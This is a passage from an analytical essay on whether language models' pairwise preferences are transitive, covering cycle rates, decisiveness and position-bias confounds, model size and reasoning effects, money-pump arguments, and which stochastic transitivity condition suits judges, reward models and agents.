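For a chooser as decisive as GPT-4o, the model predicts cycles in about 2.4% of triples in single answers and 0.2% in majorities. The researchers don't define whether their reported 2.5% refers to single answers or majorities. If it refers to single answers, GPT-4o has about as few cycles as a perfectly ordered chooser would, but if it refers to majorities, it has roughly ten times as many. This comparison is rough because real scores may not be normally distributed and the coin-flip figure of 33% remains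 unexplained. The researchers also asked about only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs and favoured pairs with similar scores when fitting their model, although they say they used random pairs for evaluation.

They also report a measure that is closer to a test of order. They fitted scores to some pairs and used those scores to predict the majority choice on others. The predictions were right for 92.0% of GPT-4o's pairs, compared with 50.3% for coin flips, and models with higher MMLU accuracy were more predictable. This is good evidence that GPT-4o has an order, but weaker evidence that the order improves with scale, because decisiveness also affects this measure. Under the same simple model, someone who knew the true scores would correctly predict about 88% of 20-answer majorities for a chooser with an average confidence of 70%, and about 97% for one with an average confidence of 90%.

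Larger models are more decisive partly because they have less position bias. When a model answers "A" in both orders of the same two options, *Utility Engineering* interprets this as indifference. GPT-4o does this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always takes the money when the amount is $10,000 and the car when the amount is $1,000. That supports the interpretation for GPT-4o. But a weak model might repeat a letter because it can't reliably connect the letters with the options. It would then also do badly on MMLU, which asks for a letter too, so some of the correlation between MMLU accuracy and cycles could come from this shared format.

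### How to separate order from firmness

With an open-weight model, an experimenter could remove most of the difference in decisiveness by rescaling the log-odds. They would read the log-odds for every pair, average them over both orders, and multiply all of the small model's averages by the same number, chosen so that its average confidence matches the large model's. This works like lowering the temperature, so the same option still wins each pair.

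If the two models then had similar cycle rates, the original gap probably came from a difference in decisiveness. If the small model still had more cycles, its preferences would be less orderly. At 90% confidence, for example, the simple noise model predicts a cycle rate of 2.6%, so 8% would be hard to explain by noise around one ranking.

Token probabilities are often unavailable for closed models, but the experimenter can still simulate a well-ordered chooser for each model, as the film-preference study did with its fitted Bradley–Terry baseline. The experimenter can then compare models by how much their cycle rates exceed their baselines. A raw cycle rate from 20 answers depends too much on how decisive the model is, whether the rate counts single answers or majorities.

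### Seven models in order of size

Chawla and colleagues subtracted the shortfall that a strongly transitive baseline would produce, so their excess shortfalls already allow for some of this noise. Here are the median excesses on the Moral Machine dilemmas, from the smallest model to the largest.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Excess shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 7 | 0.0924 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.0864 |
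| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 0.0776 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.0393 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 0.0259 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.0329 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 35 | 0.0859 |

The excess mostly falls up to 20 billion parameters, but the largest model's excess is nearly as high as the second smallest's. The Spearman correlation between size and excess is −0.59, which could easily be chance with only seven models (p is about 0.16). Without Qwen 3.6 it would be −0.93, so the apparent trend depends heavily on one model.

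The other three tasks show a clearer decline than moral dilemmas. The correlation is −0.83 for jokes, −0.94 for city populations and −0.70 for half-lives, where there are figures for only six models. The decline for city populations is probably because larger models know more of the answers. Qwen 3.6 has an excess of just 0.0002 on that task, as expected of a model that knows nearly all of them.

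Subtracting a baseline doesn't fully remove the effect of decisiveness. Suppose a model's log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 1 for A over C. The probabilities are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.73, so the shortfall from the strong condition is 0.15. If all three log-odds were one-tenth as large, the shortfall would be about 0.02, and if they were five times as large, it would be less than 0.01. The model violates the strong condition in all three cases, but the violation looks small when its answers are very uncertain or very firm. A larger model's smaller excess over the baseline could therefore be due only to firmer answers.

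The seven models come from five developers and differ in age and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Comparing models from the same developer doesn't either. Gemma 4 31B has a smaller excess than Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks, but it is also a newer generation. Qwen 3.6 35B does better than Qwen 2.5 14B on jokes and populations, but its excess on moral dilemmas is more than twice as large.

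### Size, chat tuning and reasoning

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is older but allows a better comparison of size, because it includes two model families, each with two sizes from the same generation. Ten models compared the coherence of summaries, the relevance of documents to a query, and the order of events in a story. The transitivity score is the share of sampled five-item sets that contain no cycle. Random choices would score about 12%.

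| Model | Summaries | Documents | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88.3% | 68.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.6% | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 92.8% | 92.5% | 97.2% |
| Phi-3 medium | 96.2% | 93.7% | 93.4% |

The larger model scored higher in four of the six comparisons. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the larger one scored higher in all six. This is some evidence that size matters within a family, though only for models that are more than two years old.

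The scores without reasoning may also make weak models look better than they are. Mistral 7B scored 95.1% on summaries, but it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 59.9% of pairs. If the items always appear in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first one produces a perfectly transitive ranking. A more capable model with less position bias could then get a lower score even if its judgments were better.

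Reasoning lowered transitivity in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task, and left it unchanged in the other. Some drops were very large, such as Llama 2 7B's fall from 88.3% to 42.6% on summaries. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons may apply a different standard to each comparison. Randomness in the written reasoning is another possible cause. The researchers also asked models to reason about the same comparison ten times at temperature 0.7, and measured how often the answers agreed with the majority. Models with higher agreement had higher transitivity scores on all three tasks. The researchers conclude that transitivity is a useful indicator of a model's stability, but the two measures would also correlate if both mostly reflected decisiveness.

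Two of the seven open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 14B and DeepSeek-R1 14B, have the same size and nearly the same starting point, because DeepSeek made the second by training a version of the first on reasoning examples from a much larger model. The reasoning model has a smaller excess on jokes (0.0240 against 0.0379), populations (0.0168 against 0.0303) and half-lives (0.0214 against 0.0551), but about twice the excess on moral dilemmas (0.0776 against 0.0393). Reasoning may help most when there is a fact to work out, but one pair of models isn't enough evidence to establish that.

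The effect of chat tuning is harder to judge. All the models listed in *Utility Engineering* are chat models, so the effect of tuning can't be separated from that of scale there. In the first Llama study, all the violations came from chat or instruct versions, but most came from a single model. Testing base and chat versions of the same model with exact token probabilities would be more informative, provided the experimenter also matched the two versions for decisiveness.

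The existing data could show more about the effect of parameter count. *Utility Engineering* lists seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 in its appendix, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and seven of Qwen 1.5, from 1.8 to 110 billion. Comparing the cycle rate at each size within one of these families with an equally decisive baseline would give much better evidence about size than a trend across 23 models from different developers.

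### Newer models

Studies of language model judges provide little evidence that violations generally fall as models become more capable. GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo mainly because of ties, and in later studies more capable judges were sometimes less consistent than weaker ones. In Jahan and colleagues' comparison of long answers, GPT-4o had fewer cycles than two newer models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

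In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, published in July 2026, choices were almost perfectly transitive for 11 of the 12 models, which leaves little room for violations to fall as models grow. The portfolios were also easy to rank, since each had only two numbers describing it.

The models' order of preference among portfolios was more stable than the strength of those preferences. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the others could change how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. A model can still satisfy the weak condition after such changes unless it is nearly indifferent, but it may no longer satisfy the moderate and strong conditions. Good transitivity scores in this experiment therefore don't show that the models would satisfy those two conditions in other contexts.

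The most direct evidence on newer models comes from *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models from ten providers. The researchers ranked the models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. The models' scores ranged from 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57 (GPT-5.4). Each model chose which of two questions to answer or which of two work tasks to begin, then had to do what it chose. More capable models had fewer cycles, and the researchers present this as confirming the earlier result in a setting where choices have consequences.

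The same confound applies, because the more capable models also had stronger preferences. The design also seems to test only for cycles in single answers. In the main question experiment, each model compared 900 pairs, with the order of the two options randomized for each comparison. A model that always picked the first option would therefore appear to choose at random, and about 25% of its triples would be cyclic.

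Several of the models had a large position bias. The researchers corrected for it when measuring preference strength by fitting a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for position, but the bias would still affect a cycle count based on the raw choices. If the more capable models are less biased, some of the decline in cycles could reflect the smaller bias instead of more transitive preferences.

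No comparable cycle rates seem to have been published for models released since GPT-5.4.

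## Which condition an agent should be held to

The right condition depends on how the choices are used. The weak condition can protect an agent that votes over many samples, but an agent that acts on its first answer needs both the moderate condition and firm preferences. The strong condition matters most to people who want to turn choices into scores. Passing any of these tests shows very little about whether an agent has goals or whether they are good.

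### The weak condition and the money pump

The weak condition makes majority choices an order. The usual argument that an agent needs an order is the money pump, a series of trades that each look to the agent like an improvement but together leave it poorer.

Suppose an agent's majority choices form the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A. The agent holds C, and a trader offers B in exchange for C and a small fee. The agent prefers B, so it accepts. It then pays to swap B for A, and pays again to swap A for C. It now has C again but has paid three fees, and the trader can start over.

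This can't go on if the majority choices form an order without ties. Every swap the agent accepts moves it up its ranking, so with n options it pays at most n − 1 fees before it holds its favourite. The same holds if some votes are tied, as long as the agent then keeps what it has. An agent that acts on majority votes can therefore be exploited in this way if and only if its majorities cycle. The argument assumes that the fee is too small to change any choice and that the agent takes enough samples to find the true majority.

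An agent that acts on a single sample can lose fees even with two options, where transitivity imposes no constraint. Suppose P(A,B) is 0.7 and the trader always offers the option the agent doesn't hold. In the long run, the agent holds A 70% of the time and accepts 30% of the offers to swap it for B. It holds B the other 30% of the time and accepts 70% of the offers to swap it for A. It therefore pays on 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of offers for as long as the trader keeps making them.

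Larger fees limit the agent's losses because they make it less willing to swap. If the fee lowers the log-odds of accepting by 1, the agent in this example pays on 21% of offers instead of 42%. If the fee lowers them by 5, the agent pays on about 0.5%.

With three options, the losses also depend on P(A,C). The trader offers C to an agent that holds A until it accepts, then sells it B and then A in the same way. For the first chooser in the table, the three swaps take an average of 1/0.49 + 1/0.95 + 1/0.95 = 4.15 offers, or 72 fees per 100 offers. The table assumes that the trader uses the most profitable sequence of offers for each chooser.

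| P(A,B), P(B,C), P(A,C) | Strictest requirement met | Fees when acting on true majorities | Fees when acting on one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.51 | Weak | At most 2 in total | 72 per 100 offers |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | Strong | At most 2 in total | 14 per 100 offers |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.997 | Bradley–Terry | At most 2 in total | 10 per 100 offers |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | Mixture of rankings only | 100 per 100 offers | 67 per 100 offers |

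When sampled once, the chooser that passes only the weak condition loses slightly more than the one whose majorities form a cycle. Voting helps the first chooser less than the table suggests, because its majority for A over C is small. A vote over 101 samples still picks C 42% of the time, so the agent would pay about 68 fees per 100 offers. The moderate condition would require P(A,C) to be at least 0.95. At 0.95, a vote over five samples would pick C about 0.1% of the time.

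The best objection to the weak condition, made by Regenwetter and colleagues, is that majorities can cycle even when every choice follows a consistent ranking. Their adviser, who always meets at the place nearest to that day's classroom, might pay a small fee each day to change the meeting place. She would end the week where she started, but she would have had a shorter walk each time, so nobody has exploited her. This defence works only if something relevant changes between trades, so it doesn't help a language model that draws a new ranking at random while its situation stays the same.

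### The moderate condition and options that are hard to compare

He and Natenzon prove that a chooser satisfies their version of the moderate condition exactly when its choice probabilities have the form

P(x,y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x,y)).

Here u(x) is the value of option x, and F is a strictly increasing function with F(t) = 1 − F(−t). The new term, d(x,y), measures how hard x and y are to compare. A larger d brings the choice probability closer to 1/2. It has to behave like a distance, which includes satisfying the triangle inequality, d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C).

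One direction of the proof, due to Henry Halff in 1976, is short. Suppose P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 1/2, so that u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C). The triangle inequality gives

(u(A) − u(C)) / d(A,C) ≥ [(u(A) − u(B)) + (u(B) − u(C))] / [d(A,B) + d(B,C)].

The right side is a weighted average of the ratio for A and B and the ratio for B and C, so it is at least the smaller of the two. Since F is increasing, P(A,C) must be at least the smaller of P(A,B) and P(B,C). To prove the other direction, He and Natenzon use each option's place in the majority ranking as its value. They construct distances that reproduce the order of the choice probabilities, and show that these distances satisfy the triangle inequality when the moderate condition holds.

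Without the triangle inequality, the same formula describes every chooser that satisfies the weak condition. This includes a chooser that picks A over B with probability 0.95, B over C with probability 0.95, and A over C with probability only 0.51. If F is the logistic function, fitting these probabilities requires d(A,C) to be about 74 times as large as d(A,B) + d(B,C).

There is a good reason to hold an agent to the moderate condition, which is that someone who is sure that A is better than B and that B is better than C has an easy way to compare A with C, however hard the direct comparison is. The best objection is that the agent has to think of B when only A and C are on offer. A language model that must reply in one token has no chance to do that, so the demand is fairer for a model that can reason first.

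In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) arrive at nearly the same standard without assuming anything about values or distances. They choose a threshold λ between 0 and 1, and call an option acceptable if the chooser picks it at least λ times as often as the alternative. If only one option is acceptable, they infer a preference for it. They call a chooser "maximally rational" if these preferences are transitive at every possible threshold.

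For pairwise choices, every moderately transitive chooser is maximally rational. Every maximally rational chooser also satisfies the moderate condition whenever P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both above 1/2, so the two standards can differ only at exact ties.

Ok and Tserenjigmid adapt an example from Tversky that falls into this gap. A traveller can't decide between Paris and Rome and tosses a coin. The traveller always chooses Paris with a $1 discount over Paris at full price, but still tosses a coin between discounted Paris and Rome. This violates even the weak condition, which would require full-price Paris to win at least half the time against discounted Paris. Yet the choices are reasonable, since a dollar doesn't help someone who is undecided between two cities. The traveller is maximally rational by Ok and Tserenjigmid's definition, which allows preferences to be incomplete.

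They also define an index of rationality, which for pairwise choices is the share of thresholds at which the chooser passes. Applied to some of the choosers above, it gives the following results:

- A chooser that always follows a cycle scores 0.
- The chooser with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.51 scores 0.09.
- The Condorcet chooser, with probabilities of 2/3 around the cycle, scores 0.5.
- A chooser with probabilities of 0.51 around the cycle scores 0.96.

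The index treats a tiny majority cycle as a small fault, and a large violation of the moderate condition as a serious one even when there is no cycle. That seems right for an agent that acts on single samples. But the index doesn't measure exploitability. A chooser that flips a coin for every pair gets a perfect score of 1, even though it pays a fee on half of all offers.

### The strong condition and one score per option

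Anyone who assumes that each option has one score and that every comparison is equally noisy has already assumed the strong condition. The condition is also useful for estimation. Shah and colleagues prove that if a chooser satisfies it and answers once for each pair of n options, one can estimate all the choice probabilities with an average squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. This is nearly as good as for the Bradley–Terry model, even though the strong condition allows far more patterns of choice probabilities.

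This works because each answer helps to estimate the probabilities for many other pairs. If A ranks above B, the strong condition means that A is chosen over any third option at least as often as B is.

Under the moderate and weak conditions, the worst-case error doesn't shrink as n grows. A slight variation on Shah and colleagues' construction shows why. Number the options from best to worst, and let each odd-numbered option beat each later even-numbered one with any probability from 0.51 to 1. In every other pair, the earlier option wins 51% of the time. For any three options A, B and C, ranked in that order, at least one of P(A,B) and P(B,C) is then 0.51, so the moderate condition requires only that P(A,C) be at least 0.51. The probabilities for about a quarter of all pairs can therefore vary independently within the range. One answer per pair isn't enough to distinguish a probability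 of 0.6 from one of 0.9, and the answers on other pairs don't help.

Analysts therefore have reason to hope that the strong condition holds, but that doesn't give an agent a reason to satisfy it. The argument also has much less force for language models than for people, because an experimenter can ask a model about each pair many times, or read the probabilities directly from its tokens, and then doesn't need information from other pairs. The estimator that achieves the best rate is also impractical for large n, because it has to search through the possible rankings, and the general-purpose fast method that Shah and colleagues analyse has a weaker guarantee.

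The best objection to the strong condition is that it assumes all pairs are equally easy to compare. In an example that He and Natenzon attribute to the statistician L. J. Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still can't choose between it and the pony.

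He and Natenzon's formula can reproduce this. Suppose the values are 0.2 for the bicycle with the bell, 0.1 for the plain bicycle and 0 for the pony, and the distance is 0.02 between the two bicycles and 1 between either bicycle and the pony. With a logistic F, the child picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 99.3% of the time, the plain one over the pony 52.5% of the time, and the one with the bell over the pony 55.0% of the time. The moderate condition requires the last figure to be at least 52.5%, which it is. The strong condition would require at least 99.3%, even though adding a bell should have little effect on the choice between a bicycle and a pony.

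Real choices can follow the same pattern. In an experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, which He and Natenzon describe, 21 students chose between lotteries. The experimenters adjusted two of the lotteries, one risky and one safer, until each student was about equally likely to pick either. A third lottery had a larger prize and a higher chance of winning than the safer one. Students chose it over the safer lottery 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time.

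Researchers disagree about how often people violate the strong condition. He and Natenzon quote a 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues, which found that it is "frequently violated". Shah and colleagues quote a 1997 study by Ballinger and Wilcox, which found that it "usually survives scrutiny". The findings may differ because violations occur mainly when some pairs of options are much more alike than others.

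In a 2026 study of complexity, Si attributes many apparent violations to pooling people with different tastes. Differences in taste explained the snack and image data better than comparison difficulty did, which weakens the human evidence that some pairs are harder to compare than others. The study doesn't rule out comparison difficulty, however, because with up to five options a mixture of rankings can also reproduce the choices of any moderately transitive chooser. Si's snack figures, for instance, satisfy the moderate condition.

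Si's proposed test is designed for pooled data because researchers can rarely ask one person about every pair often enough. They can ask a single language model that often, which rules out differences between people as an explanation for the results. The model itself may still hold several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues propose.

### Mixtures of rankings and the coin-flipping politician

A mixture of rankings is a natural standard for a model that is meant to express several viewpoints. When people disagree on a question, a model that varies its answers among several of their views may represent them better than one that always gives the most popular view. The mixture test checks whether the model's answers could have come from a set of consistent views.

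Ok and Tserenjigmid object that an individual isn't rational just because each of their views is consistent. They imagine a politician who tosses a coin before each statement to decide whether to speak as a staunch Republican or an astute socialist. Every statement follows a coherent ideology, but few people would call the politician rational.

Pairwise choices can fail to reveal that this politician switches between two ideologies. Suppose the options are a left-wing policy, a compromise and a right-wing policy, and the two ideologies rank them in opposite orders. The politician then picks each option half the time in every pair, which satisfies all three conditions. But when all three options are on offer, the politician picks the left-wing policy half the time, the right-wing policy half the time and the compromise never, even though the compromise does as well as either of the others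 in pairs. For Ok and Tserenjigmid, this makes the politician minimally rational, the lowest possible rating. An experimenter who wants to detect this kind of switching in a model should therefore also offer it three or more options at once.

Two rankings can't produce a cycle of strict majorities. If one has more than half the weight, the majority always follows it, and if they have equal weight, every disagreement between them is a tie. Three rankings are enough for a cycle, as Condorcet's paradox shows. Ok and Tserenjigmid examined the choices of 26 people from Tversky's experiment and the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues. Of the 26, seven made choices that fitted a mixture of rankings but violated the moderate condition, and four made choices that fitted a mixture but violated even the weak condition. With only 20 answers per pair, some of these violations may be sampling error.

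How long a model keeps a ranking also matters. If it keeps one ranking throughout a conversation, a trader can't lead it round a cycle within that conversation, even if its choice probabilities averaged over many conversations are cyclic.

### Matching the condition to the use

An agent that acts on its first answer should satisfy the moderate condition, and its choice probabilities should also be close to 0 or 1 wherever reversing a decision is costly. Lowering the temperature is an easy way to make it more decisive. Going from 1 to 0.2 would cut the two-option money pump's earnings from 42 fees per 100 offers to about 3. But if the majorities form a cycle, a lower temperature increases the agent's losses. The same change raises token probabilities of 2/3 around the cycle to 0.97, so the trader earns 97 fees per 100 offers instead of 67. Developers should check for majority cycles before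 lowering the temperature.

For an agent that votes over samples, the weak condition is enough if the majorities are large enough for its number of samples to detect reliably. Passing with a majority of 51% is of little use to an agent that takes ten samples. Such an agent could treat close votes as ties and keep what it has, which would also reduce the harm from small cycles.

A judge that ranks answers needs to satisfy the strong condition if it compares every answer with a single baseline, as AlpacaEval does. If it compares all the answers with one another, it doesn't need to, and frequent reversals on close pairs do little harm. The method of turning verdicts into a ranking still matters. Shah and colleagues describe a case in which A and B each win half of their direct comparisons, but A always beats C and B beats C only 75% of the time. The comparisons with C show that A is stronger,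 and ranking by average win rate puts A first. Choosing the ranking that reverses the fewest verdicts may not, because when A and B are next to each other, their order depends only on their direct comparisons, which are tied.

A reward model gives each answer a score, and developers use the scores to train a language model. A typical reward model learns these scores by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to human comparisons. Because each answer gets one score, the probabilities derived from the scores always satisfy the strong condition, so researchers should test the condition on the human comparisons instead.

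Bradley–Terry scores can rank a pair in the wrong order when the comparisons fail strong stochastic transitivity, as they do in Si's snack data. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time and fruit snacks 61% of the time, and M&M's beat fruit snacks 58% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows the average win rates, which are 72.5% for KitKat, 40.5% for fruit snacks and 37% for M&M's. The fitted scores therefore put fruit snacks above M&M's, although most people who compared the two chose M&M's. A language model trained on these scores would learn to prefer fruit snacks to M&M's.

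### Why passing shows neither goals nor good ones

A program that always picks the option that comes first alphabetically satisfies every condition, and a trader can't money-pump it for long, but it isn't trying to achieve anything and would take no steps to obtain the option it picks. Ok and Tserenjigmid use "rational" in a similarly modest sense, to mean that choices from larger sets agree with choices between pairs.

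The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (who had no part in the estimation result) made a more general version of this point in a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can depend on the entire history. The function only has to assign 1 to histories in which the agent acts exactly as it actually does and 0 to all others. Even a robot that constantly twitches maximises such a function. Being able to describe an agent as maximising a utility function is therefore no evidence that it has goals.

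Pairwise tests avoid part of this problem because the experimenter fixes what counts as an option. A is the same option whatever the agent held before, so an agent can fail the test. But the result depends on whether the experimenter's descriptions of the options include everything that matters. Regenwetter's adviser seems to have cyclic preferences if "the coffee shop" is one option, but a clear order each day if "the coffee shop on Monday" and "the coffee shop on Friday" are different options.

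Passing also doesn't show that preferences last. A model could pass tests on both Monday and Tuesday by following one ranking throughout the first and the opposite ranking throughout the second.

Some AI safety researchers expect capable agents to become more coherent anyway, because agents with inconsistent preferences would keep losing resources. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the theorems usually cited for this don't establish it. An agent can lack a preference between two options and still avoid losses if it never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose the traveller swaps discounted Paris for Rome on a coin toss and is then offered full-price Paris. The traveller violates the weak condition but can still avoid a loss by refusing the offer, because full-price Paris is worse than the discounted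 trip already given up. So the pressure to avoid losses doesn't necessarily push an agent towards a complete ranking, and a failed test doesn't prove that the agent is exploitable.

None of the conditions can distinguish good preferences from bad ones, because reversing every preference leaves the results unchanged. A model that reliably picks the least harmful option would get the same results on every test as one that reliably picks the most harmful. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to look at which options each model ranks highest.
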